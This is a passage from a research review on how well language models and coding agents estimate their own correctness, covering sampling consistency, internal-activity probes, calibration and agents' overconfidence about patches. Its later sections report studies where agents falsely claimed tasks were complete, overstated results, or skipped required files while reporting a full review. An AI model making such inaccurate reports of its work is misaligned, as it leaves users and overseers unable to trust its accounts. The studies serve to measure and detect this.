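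A second model can expose a stable error if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's stable errors. But Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases, about twice as often as their general preferences for each letter would predict. Models are more likely to match by chance when there are only three wrong options than in free-form answers, but shared misconceptions could also contribute.

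Common misconceptions are especially hard for this method. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of just 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA's questions about them.

### Paying for the samples once

Generating an answer and ten samples takes eleven runs, while stated confidence takes one. Grouping the samples adds more work, because if all ten differ, the program has to compare 45 pairs and test each in both directions. Stopping as soon as the answers agree can reduce the number of samples. In Ding's data, such a rule needed about 20 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate.

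Another option is to sample during training and teach the model to state the resulting confidence score in a single reply. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and preregistered the plan, including a stopping rule. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, and the AUROC was 0.554.

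Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of right answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the questions whose most common answer was right. The training failed. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, which met the rule for stopping.

The filter had removed 893 questions, including almost all those with low targets, so the model could fit the rest by stating 95% every time. Cacioli then restored the removed questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a score based on the first token's probabilities. With the same answers but randomly shuffled targets, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain came from the targets rather than practice with the format.

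The fix was only partial. The model now stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77% of those it rated at 95%, so its confidence was 17 points too low on the first group and 18 points too high on the second. Accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, and nobody has yet replicated the result in a preregistered study.

Cacioli describes the ten-sample signal as self-consistency and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for it. But the signal is based on how many answers are correct, not how many match, so computing it requires the answer key. A question with ten identical wrong answers got a target of 5%, whereas agreement would have given it the highest target. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a small model can learn from outcome labels than that it can learn from agreement. A model trained on agreement alone would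 presumably learn to state high confidence in wrong answers it gives consistently.

### Short answers and long procedures

Semantic entropy works best when an answer makes a single claim. Two six-step procedures for refilling a boiler might match except that one adds "wait for the water to cool". The longer one implies the shorter, but the shorter doesn't imply the longer, so the program puts them in different groups. Ten correct procedures could end up in ten groups, with the same entropy as ten contradictory ones.

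Farquhar and colleagues split longer text into separate claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true, but it requires many more answers. Checking eight claims with two questions each would take 48.

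A procedure is also harder to split into separate claims than a biography. Someone's birthplace doesn't depend on their profession, but whether it is safe to open a valve depends on the steps before it. A model could give the same answer about each step every time and still have the steps in the wrong order.

Agents show a similar weakness. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that repeated the same sequence of actions across runs were right more often overall. But on the hardest tasks, 52 of 61 consistent cases were scored as wrong, and roughly 70% of those appear to be real errors rather than scoring faults. A high failure rate is expected here because the study defined hard tasks as those the models mostly failed, but checking for consistency would not have caught these failures.

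Repair advice is prone to the same failure. If a model gives the usual procedure for refilling a boiler regardless of make, its answers will agree, and asking again won't reveal that a particular boiler is an exception.

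## Reading confidence from inside the model

If a chatbot names the same wrong valve every time, comparing its replies won't reveal the error, but the computation behind them might. As a model reads and writes, each layer holds a list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are the model's internal activity. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number h by a weight w and adds up the results:

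score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

A researcher trains a probe for correctness by choosing weights that give high scores when the model's answer is right and low scores when it is wrong. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the model's internal activity lies along it.

Two studies from 2026 looked for confidence in a model's internal activity and seem to disagree. One concludes that a model's stated confidence comes from a sophisticated evaluation of its answer, while the other concludes that stated confidence is largely unrelated to accuracy.

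### A rating formed before the request

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies when a model computes the confidence it states. Kumaran also led the study of GPT-4o's abstentions. The team gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, its earlier answer, a line break, and then instructions to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model's activity at each token can depend only on the text up to that token, so at the line break Gemma has processed the answer but not the request for a rating.

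The researchers first used activation steering at the line break, as in the abstention study. They added the difference in activity between 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", and Gemma's ratings rose. When they subtracted it, the ratings fell. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma writes its rating. The same change one token after the line break had no effect.

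Next they overwrote the model's activity at the answer with an average from other answers, which pushed the rating down to the lowest class. Restoring the original activity at only the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it one token later recovered none.

The researchers also swapped the model's activity at the line break between questions. When a highly rated answer received the activity from a poorly rated one, its rating dropped, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two highly rated answers didn't cause this drop, so the activity at the line break must carry information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

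Finally, they blocked some tokens from using information from others. Cutting the last token off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%. These results came from a very short prompt. With the full instructions, cutting off the line break had no effect, probably because the hundred or more tokens in between also carried the information.

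Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma evaluates an answer just after giving it, stores the result and retrieves it on request. The experiments support this well as one route to the rating, but a recovery of 24% leaves room for others, and the researchers call it the dominant route rather than the only one. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, disrupting the line break didn't change the ratings, apparently because the reasoning held the same information. The prompt also began by telling Gemma that it would see an answer it had given before, which may have led it to evaluate that answer. It is therefore less certain that Gemma evaluates its answers in ordinary conversation.

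The stored evaluation contains more than token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and activity at the line break explained a further 38%. But some of the variation in the ratings may have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the average token probability.

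### A separate signal for accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, started from accuracy instead. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B each question 50 times and recorded how often each model answered correctly. They then trained a probe to predict that success rate from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen, which has had only the first stage of training, the probe's score correlated with binned accuracy at r = 0.80. On questions it had not been trained on, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy.

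A similar probe explained up to 85% of the variation in Qwen's stated confidence. Miao and Ungar compared the directions of the two probes by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

A low cosine alone doesn't show that two signals are unrelated. Suppose h₁ and h₂ rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. A probe that uses only h₁ and one that uses only h₂ have perpendicular directions, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.9. For probes with weights a and b, the correlation between the scores is

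aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used this measure to predict how well probes trained on one kind of true and false statement would work on another. It accounted for 98% of the variation, against 56% for the ordinary cosine.

To check for hidden overlap, Miao and Ungar found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. They then removed each group in turn from the model's activity and retrained the probe for the other. The accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, and the confidence probe kept 96% to 99%. The strongest correlation they could find between the two groups was 0.40. This suggests that the two signals are mostly separate in Qwen.

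The relation also changed with the prompt. Here Miao and Ungar used simpler directions, each the average activity for high values minus the average for low ones. When the prompt asked Qwen only to rate its chance of solving a problem, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions reached +0.26. When it asked Qwen to rate and solve in one pass, the cosine fell to −0.63, so activity that went with higher stated confidence tended to go with lower accuracy. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence. That explanation looks doubtful, because the prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activity was measured at the end of the prompt, before Qwen had written any reasoning. The instruction to do both tasks seems to have been enough to change the relation.

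### Correcting the stated number

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. The probe supplied a target for each question, and they added just enough of the confidence direction to make the model state roughly that number. They tested this on competition mathematics problems, averaging 50 ratings per question.

| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE after adjustment | Improvement |
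|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar summarise the gain as four- to sevenfold, although their figures range more widely. They used outcome labels to train the probe and correct its targets but made no such correction to the original stated confidence, so the comparison favours the adjusted scores. Platt scaling or a similar method might have closed part of the gap without changing the model's activity. A developer who has the probe could also show users its score directly, so making the model state the number is useful mainly if the number has to appear in the model's own text.

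### Do the two studies conflict?

Their findings are compatible, because Kumaran and colleagues explain which number a model states, while Miao and Ungar predict whether its answer is right. A model can evaluate its answer, store the result and report it faithfully, even if the evaluation is a mediocre guide to errors. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 is consistent with this, and so is the way Kumaran and colleagues built the activity they added. They derived it from 50 answers that were all correct, so the direction that moved Gemma's ratings came from differences in confidence alone.

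Gemma also rated an answer it could see, whereas Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances before answering. This difference in timing could matter a lot, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems became informative only after it had attempted them. The choice of models probably matters less, because both studies used versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their main experiments on the instruction-tuned version, and Miao and Ungar measured their angles in the base version.

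The interpretation is still disputed. A probe shows only that a researcher with outcome labels can extract the accuracy signal. It doesn't show that the model had the signal available and failed to use it, as "readout failure" implies. In Gemma, probes could predict correctness even from positions where changing the activity had no effect on the rating. A better test would be to train both of Miao and Ungar's probes on the activity just after an answer, then change the accuracy signal and see whether the rating changes.

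### Truth, difficulty or familiarity

Like stated confidence, a probe can rank answers well just by scoring easy questions above hard ones, or familiar names above rare ones. Such a probe's low scores for questions about obscure boilers will often be justified, but they don't show whether 1.5 bar is the correct pressure for this particular boiler.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes detect something private to a model, such as whether it has retrieved a fact, by training probes on one model's activity to predict another model's errors. If probes do detect something private, Llama's activity should predict Llama's errors better than Gemma's activity does. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and five sets of questions, a model's own activity generally didn't predict its errors better. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also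 found no advantage when models predicted their own correctness rather than another model's.

However, models agree about 80% of the time on which factual questions they get right, which could hide a private signal. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity had a small advantage, about 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC when they included a larger fourth model in the comparison. It still had no advantage in mathematics.

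They also reduced each question to its names and nouns. Probes on these reduced questions kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the three factual sets, so a large part of the signal comes from what the question mentions. On simple mathematical word problems, the same reduction lowered performance to chance.

Other work suggests that a model's internal activity may carry a little information beyond the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that adding internal activity to a baseline of token probabilities and question features raised AUROC by about 0.05. It also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which rules out difficulty as an explanation. The probe tended to score the right answer higher, but its signal tracked when an answer reached its conclusion, which was usually later for the right answer.

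Familiarity with a subject is a poor guide to correctness when the model has learnt something false about it. According to Ashuach and colleagues' summary, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a model retrieving incorrect knowledge has internal states indistinguishable from those behind a correct answer. If that holds widely, probes will miss many of the stable errors that repeated sampling also misses.

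### Moving a probe to a new subject

A probe for truth should keep working when the subject changes. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on other subjects. Like Miao and Ungar, they used activity from before the answer. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models. The last column shows results for a classifier that used only a separate model's numerical summary of the question's text.

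| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (the training subject) | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.759 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.583 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.672 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.449 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.573 |

The probe carried over well to other factual subjects, where the text-only classifier lost most of its value, so the probe must use something beyond the topic of the question. It did no better than chance on word problems, although probes trained on such problems did reasonably well. Its most extreme scores also suggest that it responds to how well known the subject is. In a smaller model, Mistral 7B, the right answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.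 One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was about A. A. Milne, who is also famous, and put his birth in 1892, ten years late.

Researchers have run similar tests in which the probe separates true from false ready-made statements, rather than judging the model's own answers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, rating false ones as true, because they had picked up a feature of the wording. Probes in the middle layers handled negation but became unreliable when checking a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic.

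Ying and colleagues had more success with Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and facts within fiction, worked on the other four. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including these cases of deference, worked on every kind. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that training on many tasks didn't solve the problem of transfer, but it left the target task out of the training data, while Ying and colleagues included it. Both results suggest that a probe needs labelled examples close to the cases it will be used on.

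Rewording alone can weaken the signal. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, rearranged their word order or translated them into French and Spanish. The lower the probability a model assigned to the altered text, the worse probes could separate true statements from false ones. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline didn't come only from applying old probes to unfamiliar text. It persisted on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. This is good evidence that the separation depends on resemblance to the model's training text, though heavy typos may also make a statement harder to understand.

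### Labels and access

A probe can't replace outcome labels, because training it requires them, though not necessarily many. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. But each new kind of question may need its own labels. Few people have a labeled set of repair procedures for rare boilers, for example, and those who do could look up the answer there instead of relying on the model.

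A probe also needs the model's internal activity, which users of ChatGPT or Claude can't see. The results from Ashuach and colleagues suggest that training a probe on an open model to predict a closed model's errors could partly solve this, because one model's activity often predicts another's errors about as well as the other model's own activity does. This would still require labelled answers from the closed model, and the probe would mostly measure how hard the question is.

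### One wrong step

For a long answer, a user needs to know where it goes wrong as well as whether it does. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether probes can locate the error, using hard mathematics problems and two Qwen3 models that reason step by step. They restarted the model several times from points along each failed solution. If almost no attempt succeeded after a certain step, they treated that step as the one that ruined the solution.

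A probe trained on whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only features of the written text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The probe was well calibrated overall, but in the larger model it gave 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step at least a 50% chance of being correct. It made the same mistake on 47% of the failures where the model could still have recovered at every point tested. The probe could still be well calibrated overall because most of the solutions were correct.

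Individually, probes trained to find the step that ruined a solution did no better than a rule that guessed a late step based only on the solution's length. Similarly, a repair procedure with five correct steps and one that names the wrong valve could get a high overall score with no sign of which step to check.

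## Coding agents that predict their patches will work

Finding out whether a repair procedure works is usually expensive, because somebody has to follow it on a real boiler. Software is cheaper to test. A coding agent is a language model that can read a program's files, run commands and edit the code. Given a bug report, it returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the program, and usually a message that the problem is fixed. If the project has tests that the agent never sees, running them on the patched program gives an outcome label, and researchers can compare "this will work" with what happened. (The section "Checks outside the model: tests, proofs and sources" deals with the faults of such tests.)

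### A hundred patches, judged before and after

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of hard problems from real software projects. The average task requires changing 107 lines in about four files. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed.

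This second agent saw the task description before the work and also saw the patch afterward. At both stages it could search and read the code but couldn't run anything, which kept it from seeing test results.

| Model | Patches that worked | Mean estimate before | Mean estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
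| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Every average is at least 34 percentage points too high. The Brier scores for estimates made after the work were 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. An agent that stated 50% for every patch would have done better, scoring 0.25. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the ways of asking, the agents gave 62% of failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success, but gave only 11% of successful attempts less than a 30% chance.

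All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after it, despite having less information, but the differences are not statistically significant. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, too few to rule out that the estimates made after the work were no better than chance. The overconfidence is far too large for sampling error to explain, but the evidence that the models rank tasks better with less information is only suggestive.

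### What a plausible patch does to an estimate

One task shows how seeing a patch can mislead. The task was to let users of the web browser qutebrowser choose a new dark-mode policy from QtWebEngine, the component the browser is built on. Before any work, the agent put the chance of success at 45%. The biggest risk it named was that the programmer would have to know an exact setting name from Chromium, the software underneath QtWebEngine, without a reference to check.

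After the patch arrived, the estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed. The reviewing agent had listed what the patch added, including a new option and a check for the right software version, and judged that the logic seemed sound.

The first estimate identified a fact that the agent didn't have. A patch has to fill that gap with some name, and a well-formed name looks the same whether or not it is the right one. The quoted part of the review doesn't mention checking the name. Similarly, a reader who had worried that nobody knew which valve to open on a rare boiler might stop worrying on seeing a procedure that named one.

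Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch anchors the reviewer on how plausible it looks. The example fits this idea, but the averages give it little support. If seeing a patch generally reassured the agents, their average estimates should have risen after the work. GPT's rose by three points, but Claude's fell by three and Gemini's fell by 22, from 99%. The example's 37-point jump is therefore unusual, and the evidence for anchoring in general has to come from the small differences in AUROC.

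### Doubts halfway through

An agent's owner might hope to stop an attempt early if it is going to fail. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of the chance of success when a quarter, half and three-quarters of the work was done. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which was below its true success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%.

These doubts barely predicted failure, since confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful attempts and 38 in failed ones, so stopping its attempts whenever confidence dropped sharply would have discarded many that succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the later two.

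Other agents become more confident as they work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark of the same kind. After every command or other tool use, they asked the model how likely it was to eventually succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, so at first their confidence got better at ranking those tasks above the ones they would fail. They then slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail, and the ranking became worse than at the start. Models trained to reason were no better at any of this than the others.

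The two experiments used different questions and different agents, which probably explains the opposite trends. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. In the other study, the agent was told to evaluate progress and look for signs of confusion, and an unfinished patch has many of them.

Agents that search the web are also overconfident in their early estimates. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long search tasks, agents stated 77% confidence on average but succeeded in 31% of cases. Three ways of asking for the estimate all gave weak predictions early on, then improved sharply near the end. A search agent may eventually find a page that confirms or contradicts its answer, while a reviewer who can only read a patch gets no such evidence.

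### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

A reviewer asked whether a patch is correct can answer by listing what is right about it. Kaddour and colleagues therefore also tried telling the reviewer to find problems, such as unusual inputs that the patch would mishandle, before giving an estimate.

The ordinary reviewer and the bug-finding reviewer disagreed about a patch for Open Library, an online catalogue of books. The patch was meant to include an identifier from Project Runeberg, a digital library, in search results, and it added one line to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working, noting that the line matched the way the program handled other providers' identifiers. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function, which assembles the reply, left out the new field, so the program would fetch the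 identifier and then drop it. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

The ordinary reviewer's reason was that the change resembled earlier ones that had worked. The resemblance was real and is some evidence, but it didn't show that the identifier would reach the user. Finding that out required tracing what this program does with the field.

Bug-finding lowered the estimates of all three models. Whether it helped to find the bad patches depends on where the estimates fell most.

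| Model | Fall on patches that worked | Fall on patches that failed | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The new instruction lowered all of GPT's estimates by about the same amount. A uniform reduction improves calibration whenever estimates start too high, so ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 even though GPT got no better at distinguishing patches that worked from patches that failed. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for the patches that failed, which suggests that they detected real problems, but so few patches succeeded that neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

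Even after looking for bugs, the agents expected between 47% and 62% of the patches to work, and their Brier scores were still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Looking for bugs also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. This seems worth the money where a bad patch would do damage, mainly because the reviewer may produce a specific objection that a programmer can check, such as "the reply leaves this field out", which is more useful than a probability of 25%.

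A vote between the models would not have replaced asking them to look for bugs, because their unanimous optimism was a poor sign of success. Before the work, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were right. When instructed to find bugs after the work, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Both the timing and the instruction changed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

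### Right on average, with the failures still hidden

Kaddour and colleagues also improved GPT's calibration in a simpler way. They corrected its ordinary estimates with a curve fitted by Platt scaling, which reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. An error that small on 100 tasks suggests that they fitted and tested the curve on the same outcomes, so the result would probably be somewhat worse on new tasks.

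The corrected scores would still be little help to a programmer with 100 patches to review. Their order doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.58. Because the original estimates barely separated working patches from failed ones, the curve has to move nearly all of them close to the overall success rate, about 35%. That figure is accurate, and it is enough to decide against installing all 100 patches unread. But about 65 of them don't work, and the programmer can hardly tell which ones from the scores.

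Agents in some other settings rank their attempts better. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found confidence well above the observed success rate with all three of its prompting methods, but still describes the scores as useful for ranking. Rescaling can turn scores that rank attempts well into usable probabilities, but for GPT's patches it mostly replaced overconfident estimates with uninformative ones.

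### Taking on paid work

A false prediction of success matters most when an agent decides what to attempt. Barkan and colleagues tested such decisions by offering models small contracts to write Python code. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. Each trial had nine contracts in a row, with past results still visible in the conversation. The researchers ran 512 trials for each model and chose tasks so that the model could solve about half.

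At these stakes, a model should accept a contract when its chance of success is above 50%. Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, as does declining every contract, while perfect foresight earns $0.50 per contract.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, perhaps because they stated the two together and kept them consistent. The losses came from estimates that were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts regardless of earlier results, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and was accepting about half by the fifth contract.

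Sonnet's profit rose although it didn't get better at telling which tasks it could do. It could rank them to some extent from the start, but this didn't help while it accepted nearly everything. A model that accepts half of the contracts and succeeds at 65% of those, for example, earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = $0.15 per contract. Sonnet's stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it had mostly become less willing to take risks. No model's average estimate fell to 50%, even when the model was shown a record of failures.

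The researchers tested models from 2024 and 2025 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so that the models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances of success. The result may therefore understate what a model can do when allowed to reason about an offer.

### Reports of success

Users often get no estimate, only a message that the job is done. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, studied such messages in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage sales, stock and staff. They set up a fictional company and gave an agent, running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, orders to fulfil under a set of rules. A typical task called for 70 office chairs for two customers, with deadlines, budgets and a minimum profit margin. The agent had to write and run code to fulfil the orders, and a separate program then checked the company's database.

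The agent did well on simple tasks and worse on those with more constraints, but it "almost always reported success". In one task, a rule allowed orders only from American suppliers. Odoo stores each supplier's country, but the agent's code instead looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the supplier's name, and it ran without an error. In another, the rules required an employee's days off to be consecutive, but the agent scattered them and reported that it had finished. The paper doesn't count the false reports, so it doesn't show exactly how common they were.

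In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents with the record of what the agent had done. In 37% of the reports, they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support.

In a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted, 69% overstated what the work achieved. In about one in six, the agent took a smaller result as proof of a larger one. One agent rebuilt a faulty plugin and tested it in isolation, with a stand-in for the program it had to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it "should start normally". When the user tried it, the program still hung, because the test hadn't included the part that was causing the problem. These cases all came from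 users who noticed something wrong, so the 69% may not hold for claims that nobody challenged.

Agents also misreport work they have already done, where no prediction is needed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on tasks such as a security audit that required reviewing a set of files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to open at least one file it should have read. The agent claimed the review was complete in 53% of these incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27%. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, so the rates would probably be lower for simple jobs.

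An agent can't be sure that its patch will pass hidden tests, but it has a record of which files it opened, so a lack of information can't explain a false claim about that. When agents falsely claimed that their reviews were complete, they missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% when they touched every file.

Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, found that the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

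As with patches, a reviewer finds more unfaithful claims when it has something definite to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report along with the record of the work. When it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A version that extracted each claim and checked it against the record, guided by a list of common faults, caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Some of that improvement may come from the same researchers having written the list and labelled the claims, using the same definitions for both. A claim that the record supports can also still be wrong about whether the software works.

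### Newer models

The best evidence on newer models' predictions comes from a side experiment in *AgentTime*, by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026). Agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, then score their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average. Both often gave themselves close to 80, even for poor work. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, giving scores in the mid-90s to some programs that passed fewer than half of the tests.

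Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than ten points. On two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%, it gave itself 86%. This may be a correction for overconfidence, but Opus 5 was also much better at the task, averaging about 97%. A model that habitually rates itself at about 85% will be too low when it does very well and too high when it does badly. On PHP's source code, where both of the newer models did terribly, each guessed around 70%, and the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. So one model now underrates itself on average, but there's little sign that it can recognize its own failures. The study also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but on keeping to a time limit rather than judging their work.

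*Blind Spots* (2026) found that the open models it tested on command-line tasks still overestimate their chances of success before they start. Predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its prediction, but by less than its success rate fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

### Does a familiar form count as evidence?

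These results show that agents overestimate their success, but not why. A model may give a patch a high chance of success because it resembles fixes that usually work, and miss the detail that makes this case different.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of this idea. It collected 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, the question is how a cowboy can arrive in a town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of the horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the question is still how this is possible. The answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

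The researchers gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each, and to 100 people.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% right | 50.7% right |
| 100 people | 50.5% right | 80.5% right |

In about half of their answers to the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. The same wording misled people far less often, so the models' mistakes probably don't come from "How is this possible?" inviting a clever answer alone.

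Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model had memorised each riddle by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking for the rest. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to answer the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. This is strong evidence that the models were recalling the original answer, because difficulty alone would lower accuracy on both versions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic logic puzzles, and they behaved the same way.

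The riddle experiment is limited evidence about coding agents because the models answered without extended reasoning, which coding agents normally use. Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost much less accuracy than the others, so the weakness isn't universal. The researchers measured only the answers, not the models' confidence in them.

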